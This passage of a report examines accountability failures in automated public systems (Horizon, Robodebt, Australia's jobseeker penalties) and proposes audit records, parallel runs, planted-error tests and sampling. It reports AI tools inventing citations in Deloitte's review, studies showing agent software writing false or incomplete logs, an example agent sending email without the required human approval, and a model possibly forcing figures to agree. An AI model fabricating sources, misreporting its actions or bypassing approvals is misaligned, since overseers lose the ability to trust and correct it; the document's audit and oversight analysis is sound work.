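The Post Office board could have demanded almost any document, but it relied on what executives and lawyers told it and mostly treated the subpostmasters' complaints as a legal and public relations risk. In 2014 the accounting firm Deloitte, working for the Post Office, reviewed Horizon's documentation but did not test the software. It reported that Fujitsu could post transactions to a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's agreement. In 2016 the barrister Jonathan Swift reviewed the affair for the new chairman, Tim Parker, and recommended further investigation. On legal advice, Parker did not give Swift's report to the rest of the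 board.

The government owned the Post Office, chose its chairman and had a representative on its board, so it had the power it needed to act. But ministers described the dispute as an operational matter for the company. They had no evidence of their own, and answered MPs' questions by passing on the Post Office's assurances.

### Why the rulings against Robodebt didn't end it

From the start, Robodebt's victims could appeal cheaply to an independent tribunal that could cancel their debts. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, ruled that averaging could not prove that a person owed money. Other members reached the same conclusion, in about 29 decisions altogether.

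Each decision applied to one person, while the scheme raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The lower tier of the tribunal, which heard these cases, didn't publish its rulings, so later claimants and their advisers couldn't cite them. The department could have appealed to the upper tier, which did publish, but it accepted its losses. It thereby avoided a public ruling and continued averaging other people's income. Carney's appointment ended later in 2017 and the government didn't renew it, though there is no proof that his rulings were the reason.

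The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australia's federal government, reported on the scheme in April 2017. The report criticised the unclear letters, the poor telephone support and the difficulty of finding old payslips, and the department improved some of these things. But the report mostly examined whether the department was running the scheme fairly, and did not settle whether the law allowed averaging. It also said that the debts were accurate on the information the department had, a statement ministers could quote to defend the scheme. A deputy secretary had misled the ombudsman's office, which partly explains these shortcomings, but the office could still have checked the averaging rule against the statute.

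A court could settle the question for everyone, but the department could avoid that too, by dropping the debt of the person suing. In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a case for a nurse, Madeleine Masterton. The department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. It also dropped Deanna Amato's debt, but it had already taken her tax refund, so her case continued over a claim for about A$92 in interest until the government conceded in November 2019.

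### The penalties that no longer matched the law

Australia's next failure of this kind involved the same agency, now called Services Australia, and again did not involve AI. Since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised unemployed people who miss appointments, job searches or other compulsory tasks. A jobseeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits and two reviews of whether the tasks are within her abilities, she enters the "penalty zone". There, she loses a week's benefit for her first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' benefit for her second. After a third, she loses the benefit altogether and has to wait four weeks and apply again.

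Private employment services record most of the missed tasks. Officials at Services Australia investigate failures in the penalty zone. A large, mostly automated computer system handles much of the remaining work. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy and the system.

Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty on a jobseeker in the penalty zone who kept failing to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may". If a man forgot his morning appointment, had no excuse, and turned up the same afternoon, an official now had to consider whether stopping his benefit was an appropriate response. But nobody had changed the software, which still cancelled his payment as soon as the official recorded that he had no reasonable excuse.

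The rule in the software therefore became unlawful overnight, although nobody had changed the code. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traced how this happened. The department's policy staff thought the amendment only described existing practice, and assumed that the lawyers drafting it knew how the automation worked. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met four days later, and the department recorded that nobody had identified any effect on Services Australia.

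Both agencies had quality checks, and all of them missed the error. The department tested whether the software followed its business rules, which it did. Services Australia looked for decisions that the law didn't support, but its staff assumed that the law supported automatic cancellation.

In September 2023, outside lawyers who were advising the department on something else pointed out the problem. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice, received a draft in March 2024, and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. By then it had unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the department should have acted soon after the draft arrived. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, stopping in March would have spared roughly 130 people.

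The system had other faults as well:

| Found | Fault | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 and June 2021 | Two errors kept jobseekers in the penalty zone too long | 1,165 |
| February 2024 | The repair of those errors caused a new one, with 99 wrong penalties | 73 |
| May 2024 | Jobseekers entered the penalty zone before the required review of their abilities | 88 |
| September 2024 | Jobseekers who had lost contact had two days too few to get back in touch before losing their benefit | Still under investigation in November 2024 |

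IT staff found the first of these faults in April 2020, but the department did not release a fix until August 2023, after other staff had noticed people receiving the wrong penalties. The last fault may be by far the largest. The ombudsman's second report cites a Guardian analysis that put the number of unlawful cancellations at more than 300,000. The department paused this type of cancellation in September 2024, but then cancelled another 45 people's payments by mistake.

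### What the ombudsman added

The ombudsman's office learned of the unlawful cancellations from the department in November 2024, nearly five months after the department stopped them and 14 months after the first warning. The Australian Council of Social Service, a charity, raised similar concerns a few days later.

Unlike the 2017 report on Robodebt, the August 2025 report compared what the software did with the wording of the statute and concluded that the two agencies had acted contrary to law. It also criticised the department for failing to issue digital protections that Parliament had required in the same 2022 act. The department had put them off after the Robodebt inquiry to keep them consistent with the government's wider response. The delay left jobseekers with neither the required protections against automated errors nor improved ones.

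An ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot enforce them. The department accepted every recommendation, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) found the department's compensation process neither fair nor reasonable. Jobseekers who wanted more than the department offered had to find old records to prove their losses, much as Robodebt had required, even though the government had made the error. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of the 964 people, compared with 16 per cent of those using the service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

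By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445. Four weeks of the main unemployment benefit came to between A$1,430 and A$1,673 at the usual 2025 rates, so the payments roughly replaced the missing benefit and left little for other losses, such as the cost of losing a home. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says the government has since set aside money for people harmed by unlawful cancellations. The department also promises to remove automated decisions where the law requires it.

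### Deloitte's assurance review

In December 2024 the department hired Deloitte to examine the system, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte could inspect the code, read internal documents and interview staff, but it had no powers of compulsion. The department was also paying for the review and had agreed its scope. The Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, complained in *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government’s wilful negligence* that the scope left out inconsistent decisions by employment services.

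In *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a summary statement that accompanied the full report, Deloitte found no documented link from the law, through policy, to the rules in the software. Programmers had made so many direct fixes to the code over the years that any change risked breaking something else. Deloitte also found no sign that officials' discretion had ever been part of the system, and concluded that "assurance cannot be provided" about the system's decisions.

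Deloitte also objected to the department's habit of calling the faults "IT defects". Two of the three incidents it examined were rule errors, in which the software had run exactly as designed in 2018. Deloitte remarked that this made the software look more reliable but its decisions look less reliable.

Despite its title, Deloitte's "Statement of Assurance" did not follow Australian auditing and assurance standards, and it gave no legal opinion on individual decisions. Its conclusions are expert advice, and their value depends on how carefully Deloitte worked.

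### Invented sources

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the works cited in the full report of July 2025 did not seem to exist. On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review raised the problem with the department and Deloitte. According to correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had written neither, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that could not be found. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Carney, the former tribunal member, and used it to support advice on software architecture, although the article was about the conditions attached to welfare. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) adds that the original version contained an invented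 quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

Deloitte explained itself in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. It had used AI for two kinds of work:

- A tool based on ChatGPT, running on the department's own cloud account, helped to analyse the system's code. The department had assessed the proposal and agreed to it.
- At the end of the project, staff used ChatGPT and Deloitte's in-house assistant, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations. This produced the errors.

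Staff had given the tools a full list of sources and the draft citations, and told them to complete the citations in the right style. Asking for completion was probably the dangerous part, because a language model that has no page number or title can supply a plausible one, and a correctly formatted false citation looks better than one with a gap. The letter says that the staff had all been trained to check AI output against its sources, and that their review had caught some errors but not all. In an apology that October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

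Deloitte did not at first tell the employment department that AI was to blame for the errors, but its letter to the Department of Finance claimed that it had. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, demanded a correction. She also asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the contract, which it did. The Australian Greens, an opposition party, said in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* that the Department of Finance had learned of the errors from the press.

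Deloitte sent corrected versions on 26 September 2025. The newspaper counted more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes, while the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations referred to "a small number of corrections" on its web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", but did not list them on the page.

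A reader needs no legal knowledge to spot one error that remained after the first round. The September version of Deloitte's summary statement says that 194,670 people had their payments suspended over three months, "or on average, 48,667 per month". That figure is the total divided by four instead of three, and the correct average is 64,890. Nothing connects this mistake to AI, but it suggests that the firm's review concentrated on the footnotes.

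Deloitte says none of the corrections affects its findings. That is probably true of the main findings. The ombudsman used the statute, the agencies' answers and their internal emails to reach the same conclusion about discretion. The department has also accepted that the system did not reflect the law. The false citations mostly supported background discussion.

The code analysis is harder to judge. Rudge could check a book title in a library catalogue, but nobody outside the project could check the AI tool's conclusions about the code, which isn't public. The original report didn't mention the tool in its account of its methods. The AI errors that were found were ones a knowledgeable reader could find without the department's help. The code analysis may still have been correct, and an AI tool may well be the best way to search thousands of lines of tangled code. But Deloitte could have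 made its work much easier to trust by having programmers test a sample of the tool's conclusions and publishing how many were right.

### Registers and impact assessments

Several governments now publish registers of the algorithms they use, partly in response to scandals like these. In principle, a register lets outsiders ask questions before anyone is harmed, but the organisation using the system decides what to enter and writes the entry.

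Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. According to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, the register held 33 records in January 2025, though the government has hundreds of public bodies. Canada's register leaves out some embedded AI.

A fuller register would help only if its entries included the right details, such as the rules the systems apply. Any welfare lawyer could have compared the rule "if the official records no reasonable excuse, cancel the payment" with the word "may" in the law. No one could have detected the unlawful cancellations from an entry that said only that a computer system "supports decisions about jobseekers' compliance".

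Impact assessments take place before a system can do damage. But the people who complete them usually want the project to go ahead, and may share its mistaken assumptions. Canada's assessment of its pay assistant, for example, listed the effect on people's finances as "little to no impact". The official explanation of Australia's 2022 amendment, which was also a kind of impact assessment, reflected the department's belief that no process would have to change, and that belief caused the error. An assessor from outside the department might have asked to see the screen on which officials recorded their decisions.

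### Britain's proposed duty of candour

The British government has chosen a different remedy, a bill that would make it an offence for officials to mislead the public. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, often called the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 football stadium disaster, would also require public authorities and officials to act with "candour, transparency and frankness". It would oblige officials to assist inquiries and give bereaved families legal aid at inquests where a public body is involved. Somers-Joce (2025) notes in *A New Chapter for Governmental Candour* that the government's factsheet lists Horizon among the failures the bill is meant to address.

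The government introduced the bill in September 2025. Markson's *Duty of candour* (2026) reports that MPs approved it only in July 2026, after disagreement over how it should apply to the intelligence services held it up. At the start of December 2026 it was still in the House of Lords. The law reform charity JUSTICE's page, *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, lists a briefing for the report stage that month, when peers can vote on further amendments. According to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page, the two houses would then have to agree on any changes before the bill could become law.

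The duty has not yet been tested, but of the cases above, it might have helped most with the 2010 meeting at which Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a known bug and the risk of publicity. An official who faced prosecution for misleading the public would have had a strong personal reason to object. JUSTICE wants to broaden the offence by removing the need to prove that the deception caused harm. Proving harm can take years in a case like Horizon.

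The duty could also help ombudsmen. Public Law Project's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), a briefing for MPs, argued that it should cover officials under investigation by an ombudsman. The government now plans to include "key ombudsman investigations", according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*. Australia's experience in 2017 supports extending the duty in this way, since a misled ombudsman can end up reassuring the public about an unlawful scheme.

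Candour is much less useful against an error that nobody has recognised. The Australian policy staff and lawyers who misread each other in 2021 were not hiding anything. The Post Office's false statements about Fujitsu's error log came partly from Fujitsu, so the duty's usefulness also depends heavily on how far it covers private suppliers. The extra legal aid is for inquests, so it wouldn't have paid for a lawyer for Castleton.

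### Checks, delays and results

The delays below run from the start of the problem to the check's first public finding or, for the outside lawyers, to their private warning. The Horizon delays run from 2000, when the Post Office began using the system's data in prosecutions.

| Case | Check | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Computer Weekly | 9 years | Showed subpostmasters that they were not alone |
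| Horizon | Second Sight | 13 years | Helped to end the prosecutions, then lost its contract |
| Horizon | Richard Roll | 15 years | Contradicted the official account of remote access |
| Horizon | Group action | 19 years | Proved that Horizon had bugs and forced a settlement |
| Horizon | Auditors, board and government | Never | Had access or power, but did not stop it |
| Robodebt | Tribunal | Under 2 years | Cancelled debts one at a time |
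| Robodebt | Ombudsman | Under 2 years | Improved the letters but left the unlawful rule in place |
| Robodebt | Amato test case | Over 4 years | Ended debts based on averaging alone |
| Jobseeker penalties | Outside lawyers | 17 months | Found the unlawful cancellations, which stopped 10 months later |
| Jobseeker penalties | Ombudsman | 3 years 4 months | Explained the cause and pressed for fairer compensation |
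| Jobseeker penalties | Deloitte | Over 3 years | Found that nobody could trace the software's rules to the law |
| Deloitte's report | An academic and a newspaper | 7 weeks | Two rounds of corrections and a partial refund |
| Phoenix | Auditor General | Under 2 years | Measured the pay errors, many of which remain |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Council of State | About 6 years | Abandoned the all-or-nothing rule it had earlier upheld |
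| Michigan | Federal court | Over 3 years | Stopped collection until staff had reviewed each case |

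## Records and tests that make errors findable

The outside checks on Horizon and Robodebt took years partly because the organisations held the evidence. A deployer can shorten that delay by keeping records that other people can check and by testing its own results before anyone complains.

Contestability means that a person affected by an output can, in practice, find out what it was based on, challenge it and have it corrected. The porter lacks it if her payslip doesn't indicate that a model classified her hours, if she can complain only to a chatbot, or if the payroll office agrees with her but can't change the record.

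Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, argues that people should be able to contest the rule a program applied, not just check that the program ran correctly. They need to see the rule to contest it.

The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation. The relevant article, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, requires the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, the consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough to let people challenge the decision. The article doesn't require the deployer to hear the challenge or correct the error.

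### What the record should hold

Suppose the porter asks why the model labelled her last two hours as ordinary time. The hospital would need seven things to answer her properly:

| Item | Who probably holds it | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input data: her hours, note and personnel grade | Hospital | The values on the day, if someone has since overwritten them |
| Model version | Vendor, or the company that supplies its model | The old model itself |
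| Instructions to the model, including local settings | Vendor and integrator | The earlier wording |
| Sources consulted, such as a clause of the union agreement | Vendor's search tool and hospital's files | The text as it stood at the time |
| Output: the label and any probability | Hospital has the label, vendor the probability | The probability |
| The clerk's decision | Hospital | What she saw and how long she had |
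| Later changes, with reasons | Hospital | A link back to the original entry |

The division will vary with the product and the contract, so a customer should settle it before buying. A public body also needs to record the legal basis of each decision. Andrews notes that many government systems produce outputs without recording the rules and data behind them, so when someone challenges a decision, staff have to review it by hand.

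Ordinary software logs often don't include everything on this list. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that most agent software kept logs good enough for debugging, but that in a real regulated finance deployment none could supply the evidence for such a disclosure without extra software.

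When several agents share a task, each log may contain only part of the decision, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for combining the logs. It also asks developers to log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. This record could help an investigator, but a model's written reasons aren't always the cause of its output, so a list of the documents it opened is better evidence.

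### A second record that the agent doesn't write

A log is weak evidence if the system under suspicion wrote it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email". Its agent sends a document to a press address after somebody clicks a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. The mail server logs the delivery, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval, which the firm's policy requires.

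If the permission server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim. To prove the claim, somebody would have to match every delivered email to an approval, using a list of deliveries that the agent didn't write. For payroll, the hospital could compare the agent's log with the bank's payment list, looking for payments missing from the log and logged payments that the bank never made.

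The program that runs a coding agent usually writes the agent's log too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 such programs and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program. The researchers made one of the programs write 28 false logs, each with a hash chain, which shows whether anyone has edited an entry after it was written. All 28 passed verification because the entries were false when they were written and had not been edited since.

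Close reading of the logs was also unreliable. When the researchers altered one passage in each of 115 logs, the best AI reader flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the originals, while panels of three people flagged 37 and 10 per cent. In a later test, the researchers compared logs with an independent record of the messages between the program and the model. This exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. It also showed that one widely used program had left out some of the agent's actions in 19 of 28 runs, though no one had altered its logs.

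The independent record took up 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checked, or 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers kept. The tests used short programming tasks, so the detection rates may not hold for payroll, but the reason the seals failed applies to any log.

### What the EU will require

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

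A system that assesses benefit claims has no such list. Its vendor could log the time and result of every assessment but leave out the model's instructions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that a log can technically meet the recording duty and still be useless for human oversight. Deployers have to record more than the system does automatically. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends documenting the reviewer's name and authority, what should prompt the reviewer to intervene, and whom to contact after intervening.

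According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. A cloud software vendor may control most of the logs. Six months is also short for pay disputes, since some cases in Canada's backlog were more than six years old.

The duty may not cover the porter's case. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists software that sets pay from ratings and completion times as high-risk, but not a chatbot that tells new staff about company policies. A model that sorts overtime notes falls between the two. If it profiles individual workers, its vendor can't use the Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Systems in use before the duties start in December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities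 must make theirs comply by August 2030.

Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail. According to Zhao, by late September 2026 an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation. The European standard connects that foundation to the AI Act, so companies that follow the European standard can be presumed to comply with the Act.

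A separate draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, covers the identity and permissions of AI agents and lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. Zhao noticed that these fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect. A payroll log could therefore record that an agent changed an employee's bank account without recording the new account number.

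### Privacy, volume and trade secrets

A full record of the porter's case would contain her hours and perhaps a patient's name from her note. It would also show how long each clerk took, which a manager could use to rush the clerks. Hicks suggests that an organisation can publish error rates for the whole system, while only the person concerned needs access to her own record.

Another way to protect privacy is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a program ran correctly without revealing the data. But it can't detect a bad rule, such as Robodebt's income averaging.

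The volume of data is a weaker objection to keeping complete records, at least for payroll. If a complete record takes 50 kilobytes, the records for 100,000 payslips take 5 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Keeping old models working and paying staff to read the records both cost more.

Vendors may also refuse to disclose how a model works on the grounds that it is a trade secret. Hicks reports that in 2021 a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to let drivers it had dismissed for alleged fraud see data used by its algorithm. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit score, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the claim against the person's right to an explanation. This seems a fair compromise, although the porter might have to go to court to benefit from it.

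### Parallel runs and separate rules

A perfect record could show exactly how the hospital arrived at $840 without showing that the right answer was $860. To find wrong payslips before staff complain, the hospital has to test the results. When it replaces its payroll system, it can run the old and new ones in parallel:

1. Copy one pay period's hours, notes and personnel data, and give both systems the same copy.
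2. Calculate everyone's pay twice, but pay people from the old system only.
3. Compare the results employee by employee. If one porter gets $20 too much and another $20 too little, the totals will agree.
4. Explain every difference. Either system could be wrong, or the employer might have intended the change.
5. Repeat the test for unusual periods, such as public holidays and the end of the tax year.

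A vendor can test a new model in the same way. The update that corrected 250 of the old model's 400 errors in 10,000 overtime notes also introduced 150 new ones. If each note has only two possible labels, the two models will disagree on exactly 400 notes. At 11 minutes per note, clerks could check these in about 73 hours and find all 150 new errors before anyone lost money. They would still miss the 150 errors that both models make.

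Recalculating results with separate, fixed rules can find some of those shared errors. Somebody who didn't build the payroll system writes a small program from the union agreement, with rules such as time and a half for every hour above 40. The program takes the porter's 42 hours from the roster, ignores the model's label and calculates $860. A clerk then investigates the $20 difference from the payroll system's figure.

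The second program must not copy its rules from the first one's specification, or it will repeat any errors in them. It also can't help where the answer depends on judgement, such as whether an informal chat after a shift counts as work. A complete second calculator would be very expensive for an employer with as many pay rules as the Canadian government, but one that covered only basic pay and overtime could still check most payslips.

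The differences should go to a person rather than straight back to the model, because the *FinBalance* experiment suggests that the model may simply make the figures agree.

### Planting errors to test the checkers

The hospital can measure how well its clerks catch mistakes by planting some. A supervisor copies real overtime notes, gives some of the copies wrong labels, and mixes them into the clerks' work. The supervisor keeps a list of the copies, counts how many wrong labels the clerks catch, and removes every copy before payroll runs.

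Suppose a clerk catches 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60 per cent, and also finds 90 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 150 real errors and she missed 60. With only 50 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be between 46 and 72 per cent, so she might have missed between 35 and 105 real errors. The hospital can use the same test on an AI system that checks payslips.

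Planted errors can expose a check that barely works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled mock weapons and explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. The government ordered changes to screening procedures.

Planted errors have to be realistic. Dai and colleagues needed five rounds of repairs to the software that altered their logs before a strong AI model could no longer tell the altered logs from the originals. A hospital that plants absurd errors, such as a 900-hour week, will overestimate how well its clerks catch real ones. Clerks may also resent secret tests, especially if managers use the scores to discipline them. The hospital could tell clerks that it runs such tests and report results only for the whole team.

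### What 300 correct payslips prove

The hospital can estimate how many errors get past every other check by having an experienced clerk recalculate a random sample of payslips from the original documents, without seeing the system's answers. The sample should include payslips that no software flagged.

Suppose a hospital checks 300 randomly chosen payslips and finds no errors. If 1 per cent of all payslips were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The hospital can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate across all payslips is below about 1 per cent. A shortcut called the rule of three gives roughly the same limit. When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 divided by the sample size.

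This is less reassuring than it sounds. In a payroll of 100,000, an error rate just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 1,000 wrong payslips. A tighter limit takes much more work, here at 20 minutes a payslip:

| Payslips checked, all correct | Error rate is below about | Wrong payslips possible in 100,000 | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 333 |
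| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |

If the clerk finds one error among the 300, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6 per cent. She must still count that error in her report after correcting the payslip.

A random sample can also miss a small group entirely. If the software underpays all 100 people on a rare contract, a sample of 300 from the whole payroll has about a three in four chance of including none of them. The hospital should therefore sample night staff, people on unusual contracts and other small groups separately.

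The American food benefit programme, SNAP, has used this method for decades. State reviewers recheck a random sample of households every month, and federal staff recheck some of their work. In the 2024 financial year, the estimated payment error rate was 10.93 per cent, counting both overpayments and underpayments. But states with high error rates can face penalties, which gives their reviewers a reason to find fewer errors. The federal government published no national rate for 2015 or 2016 because of quality problems in the states' data. A hospital could reduce this problem by having its internal auditors choose the sample and recheck part of it.

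### When to stop

Finding an error does little good if the system keeps taking people's money. Deployers can decide in advance what will make them stop the system.

An agency could automatically pause recovery of a debt, and any interest and penalties on it, while the debt is in dispute. Michigan's court-ordered pause protected many people before the agency reversed its fraud findings against them. Waiting costs the state relatively little. At 5 per cent interest, a three-month pause on a $2,400 debt costs $30. Some people will dispute a debt just to delay paying it, but the agency could limit them to one pause unless they produce new evidence.

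A second rule is to investigate the system once a set number of people make similar complaints. Suppose the hospital normally gets two complaints a month about missing overtime. It would get six or more by chance in only about one month in 60, so six is a reasonable trigger. If only one affected employee in ten complains, six complaints could mean 60 wrong payslips.

The hospital should group complaints by their effect, such as missing pay for handover time, rather than by the cause a helpdesk has recorded. Otherwise, staff could file all six under user error, as Fujitsu did with Horizon complaints. Grouping can also lead staff to affected people who never complained, as it did on the programming course with the AI examiner. The hospital should not wait for the threshold to be reached before investigating a single serious complaint, such as one from an employee who received no pay.

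The investigation may show that the hospital should switch the model off. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to suspend them if they have reason to believe that normal use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Staff must still be paid while the model is off, so the hospital needs a fallback, such as paying every hour above 40 as overtime until clerks have read the notes.

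The third rule is that a vendor must notify every customer that shares a faulty component, not just the one that complained. Under the AI Act, providers must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaches the Act, and inform deployers where applicable, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. A model that mislabels overtime might not be high-risk or breach the Act, so customers should write the duty to notify into their contracts. A fixed deadline would leave less room for delay by vendors who worry that a notice will invite lawsuits.

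The notice should include the affected versions and dates, the kind of error and a way to find the records. A vendor may be able to restore the previous model within hours, but Iyer points out that other systems may already have acted on the faulty output. Each employer would still have to recalculate the affected payslips and pay the difference.
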